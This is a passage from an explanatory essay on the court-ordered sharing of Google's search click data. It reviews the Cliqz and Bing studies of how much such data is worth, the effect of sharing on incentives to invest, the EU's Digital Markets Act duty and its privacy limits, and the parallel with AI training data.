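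Appeals by both sides could change the order substantially. In July 2026 the enforcers asked the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others (MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026)). Google wants the whole verdict overturned, arguing that it won its position by competing on merit (MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026)). If Google succeeds, it will no longer have to share data. The two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December (Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*).

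### What a small search engine gains

In *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) report an experiment on the value of click data. They worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich, in April 2020. Cliqz collected a week of searches that German users of its software had made on any search engine, and sorted the queries into five groups by popularity. The researchers drew 1,000 queries from each group.

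Cliqz then reran the same queries with the same algorithm but less and less click data, from all of it down to 0.1%. If users had clicked on a page ten times after a query, the version with 50% of the data counted five clicks and the version with 1% counted none. Research assistants and several hundred online workers rated the results for 493 of the queries on a seven-point scale, without knowing which search engine had produced them.

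| Queries, by popularity | Average searches a week | Share of all searches | Effect of more data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% | 72.1 | 11% | Levels off at about 20% of Cliqz's data |
| Next 0.8% | 9.8 | 6% | Same |
| Next 4% | 3.2 | 10% | Same |
| Next 20% | 1.2 | 18% | Still improving at 100% |
| Remaining 75% | 1.0 | 56% | Still improving at 100% |

The raters thought Cliqz was about as good as Google and Bing on common queries. Cliqz's results were much worse on rare queries, while Google's were only slightly worse. The two rarest groups of queries make up 74% of all searches, so a small search engine falls behind on most of them.

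Cliqz could only test the effect of removing data, because it had none of Google's data to add. The experiment shows that Cliqz would have gained from more data on rare queries, but not that it could have caught up with Google. Klein and colleagues say that shared data is necessary for competition but probably not sufficient. Shortly after the experiment, Cliqz announced that it was closing.

They also describe a field experiment in China in which a smaller search company lost its connection to the market leader's system for suggesting searches. Clicks on its suggestions fell by 4.6%. That connection was a live service, so the finding is more relevant to the temporary supply of search results that the court ordered than to a one-off copy of old click data.

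### What Bing would gain

Bing has far more data than Cliqz had, and its gain from Google's data looks much smaller. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, took 43,991 search terms that had not appeared in Bing's records for a year and followed them for the next year. They measured how often users clicked the top result. Interest in a news story fades whatever the search engine does, so they counted only the improvement that came from Bing changing which page it put first.

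The estimated share of searches that end in a click on the top result is

a constant + 0.0056 × (n^0.054 − 1) / 0.054,

where n is the number of earlier searches for the same term. Each doubling of n adds roughly half a percentage point. Suppose Google has seen a query 64 times, Bing 8 times and a newcomer once. By this formula, having 64 searches to learn from instead of 8 would raise Bing's rate by 1.4 points, while going from 1 to 64 would raise the newcomer's by 2.6.

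Allcott and colleagues estimate that Google's data would raise the share of all Bing searches that succeed from 23.5% to 24.8%. Earlier studies of other search logs are roughly consistent with their curve. One found that going from 300 to 1,900 searches added about 2 percentage points, compared with 1.5 on their curve. Another, using Yahoo's data, found that going from 1 to 5,000 added 3 to 5 points, compared with 6.1.

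The two main studies report different shares of rare searches, but they also define "rare" differently. In Bing's records, 38.7% of searches were for terms that people entered fewer than 100 times in a year. The 74% figure for Cliqz covers terms that its much smaller group of users entered about once in a week, and many of those terms would be common at Google.

The Bing and Cliqz results do differ for common queries. The Bing curve keeps rising by about half a point with each doubling, however popular the term, whereas quality at Cliqz stopped improving. The difference may arise entirely because thousands of clicks can reveal an improvement too small for four human raters to notice. The Bing estimate also comes only from new terms, few of which become very popular, so it is least reliable for the most common queries.

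Better results would help Bing only if users noticed them. Allcott and colleagues recruited 2,354 people who search on desktop computers and paid some of Google's users to try Bing. For part of this group, they secretly reversed the order of Bing's results. Bing's later market share was 3.4 percentage points lower in that part, a difference too small to distinguish from chance, though the true effect could be as large as 9 points.

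In a market model that uses both findings, sharing the data leaves Google's share of desktop searches at 88.9% and is worth about one cent a year to each user. Making Bing the default for two weeks and then asking people to choose would cut Google's share by 15 percentage points, because many Google users had never tried Bing and liked it better than they expected.

Allcott and colleagues call their data-sharing analysis speculative, and it covers two search engines and no chatbots. Microsoft supplied the data, three of the five researchers have worked at Microsoft Research, and a fourth has been a litigation consultant for Google. A company like Cliqz would have more to gain from shared data than Bing, so the result doesn't show that sharing is useless to newcomers.

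### Does sharing discourage collecting?

Compulsory sharing can weaken the market leader's incentive to invest. Suppose a new search feature would cost Google $100 million and bring in $90 million of advertising. The data from the extra clicks would be worth another $30 million if no rival had it, so Google would gain $20 million by building the feature. If rivals also got the data, it might be worth only $5 million to Google, which would then lose $5 million on the feature.

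Rivals may also stop collecting their own data. Suppose Green could spend $6 million paying people to try its search engine, and the resulting clicks would raise its earnings by $8 million. If Google's data will arrive next year for almost nothing and overlaps with most of what Green would learn, Green's own clicks might add only $3 million, so Green does better to wait. Its results stay worse in the meantime, and the market ends up with one independent source of data instead of two.

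Klein and colleagues argue that Google would have no reason to stop recording clicks, because a search engine records them as a by-product of answering queries, at almost no extra cost. Their argument doesn't fully answer the example, in which Google gives up the feature but keeps recording clicks. It does mean that sharing can reduce investment only in projects that wouldn't be worth doing without the data they produce.

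Prüfer and Schottmüller (2021) go further and conclude from a theoretical model that sharing can increase investment. In the model, user data makes improvements cheaper, so if a small search engine spends heavily on a better product, the leader can copy it at lower cost and regain its lead. Investors foresee this and don't fund the small firm, and the leader, facing no threat, invests little itself. Shared data removes the leader's cost advantage, so both have more reason to invest. The conclusion holds only if data lowers the cost of improvement by a lot. Jens Prüfer also co-wrote the Cliqz study, so the two studies aren't independent.

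The more Google's data is worth, the more sharing it would help rivals and the more it would weaken Google's incentives. It is therefore hard to argue consistently that sharing would be both useless to rivals and ruinous to Google. If the data would add only 1.3 points to Bing's click rate, for example, sharing would give Bing little and take little away from Google.

The terms of the judgment also limit the damage. Google keeps its algorithms and the engineering that takes most of its effort. Rivals may get as few as two releases of user data, and they still need fresh clicks of their own because clicks on last year's news are of little use today. Those that rely on Google's live results can use fewer of them each year. A rival that waits instead of investing could also lose its approval, which requires it to show every year that it still plans to invest.

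Some loss of incentive may be welcome. Google was spending $26 billion a year on default positions, and part of what it bought was data that rivals would not have. If sharing makes those positions less valuable, Google may bid less for them and a competitor may win a few.

### The European duty

The European Union imposes a similar duty without first having to prove a violation. Article 6(11) of its Digital Markets Act, which has applied to the largest platforms since March 2024, requires Google to give competing search engines data on users' queries, clicks and views when they ask for it.

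| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Remedy for an illegal monopoly | Standing rule for the largest platforms |
| Price | Marginal cost | Fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory |
| Advertising data | No | Yes |
| Facts about the web index | Yes | No |
| AI chatbots | Yes, if they answer general questions | Only if they count as search engines |
| Duration | Six years | No end date |

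The European duty has had little visible effect so far. Klein and colleagues note that Google's worldwide market share hardly moved between May 2022 and September 2024, though that period includes only the first six months of the duty and most users live outside Europe. The terms are still in dispute. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* that Google appealed in September 2026 against the European Commission's requirement that it share search histories. Google says the data would not be anonymised enough and would expose people's private searches.

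The privacy objection benefits Google commercially, but the problem is real. A query that combines someone's street, an illness and a doctor's name is probably unique and could identify them. A simple way to protect such people is to release only queries that at least, for example, 50 different users have entered. But that would remove most of the rare queries and leave the common ones, on which even Cliqz was already about as good as Google.

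The American judgment has the same weakness. It leaves the privacy rules to the enforcers and their committee, and the number of data releases depends partly on how useful the data still is after those rules are applied. An article in Tech Policy Press expresses doubt that rivals will get useful data in time, and quotes Judge Mehta's acknowledgement that protecting privacy won't be easy.

### How much clicks resemble training data

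AI developers that qualify will mostly use Google's data to help their chatbots find web pages, not to make the underlying model more capable. Click data helps a chatbot choose a reliable page about today's train strikes, but it doesn't teach the model to draft a lease. Even for finding pages, a chatbot may not need all the shared data. The Tech Policy Press article points out that Google supplies its own Gemini model with web pages through a system that draws on a smaller set of good sites.

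Like purchased training data, clicks are non-rival and have diminishing returns: another thousand on the first result for "weather" would add almost nothing.

Search clicks and training tasks differ mainly in how firms obtain them. Google gets clicks free as a by-product of people's searches, whereas a developer that wants legal tasks has to pay lawyers to write them. A court order to share those tasks would discourage developers from ordering them, just as a data pool's rules can. The argument that sharing does not discourage production of a by-product is fairly strong for search, but it does not apply to data that a firm pays to have made.

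Records of how people use a chatbot, such as which answers they copy, rephrase or mark as bad, are the AI industry's closest equivalent to search clicks. Popular developers collect these records as a by-product, and a newcomer can't buy them. An order like the one against Google would therefore suit these records better than purchased tasks. But chatbot conversations are often longer and more personal than search queries, and would be even harder to anonymise.
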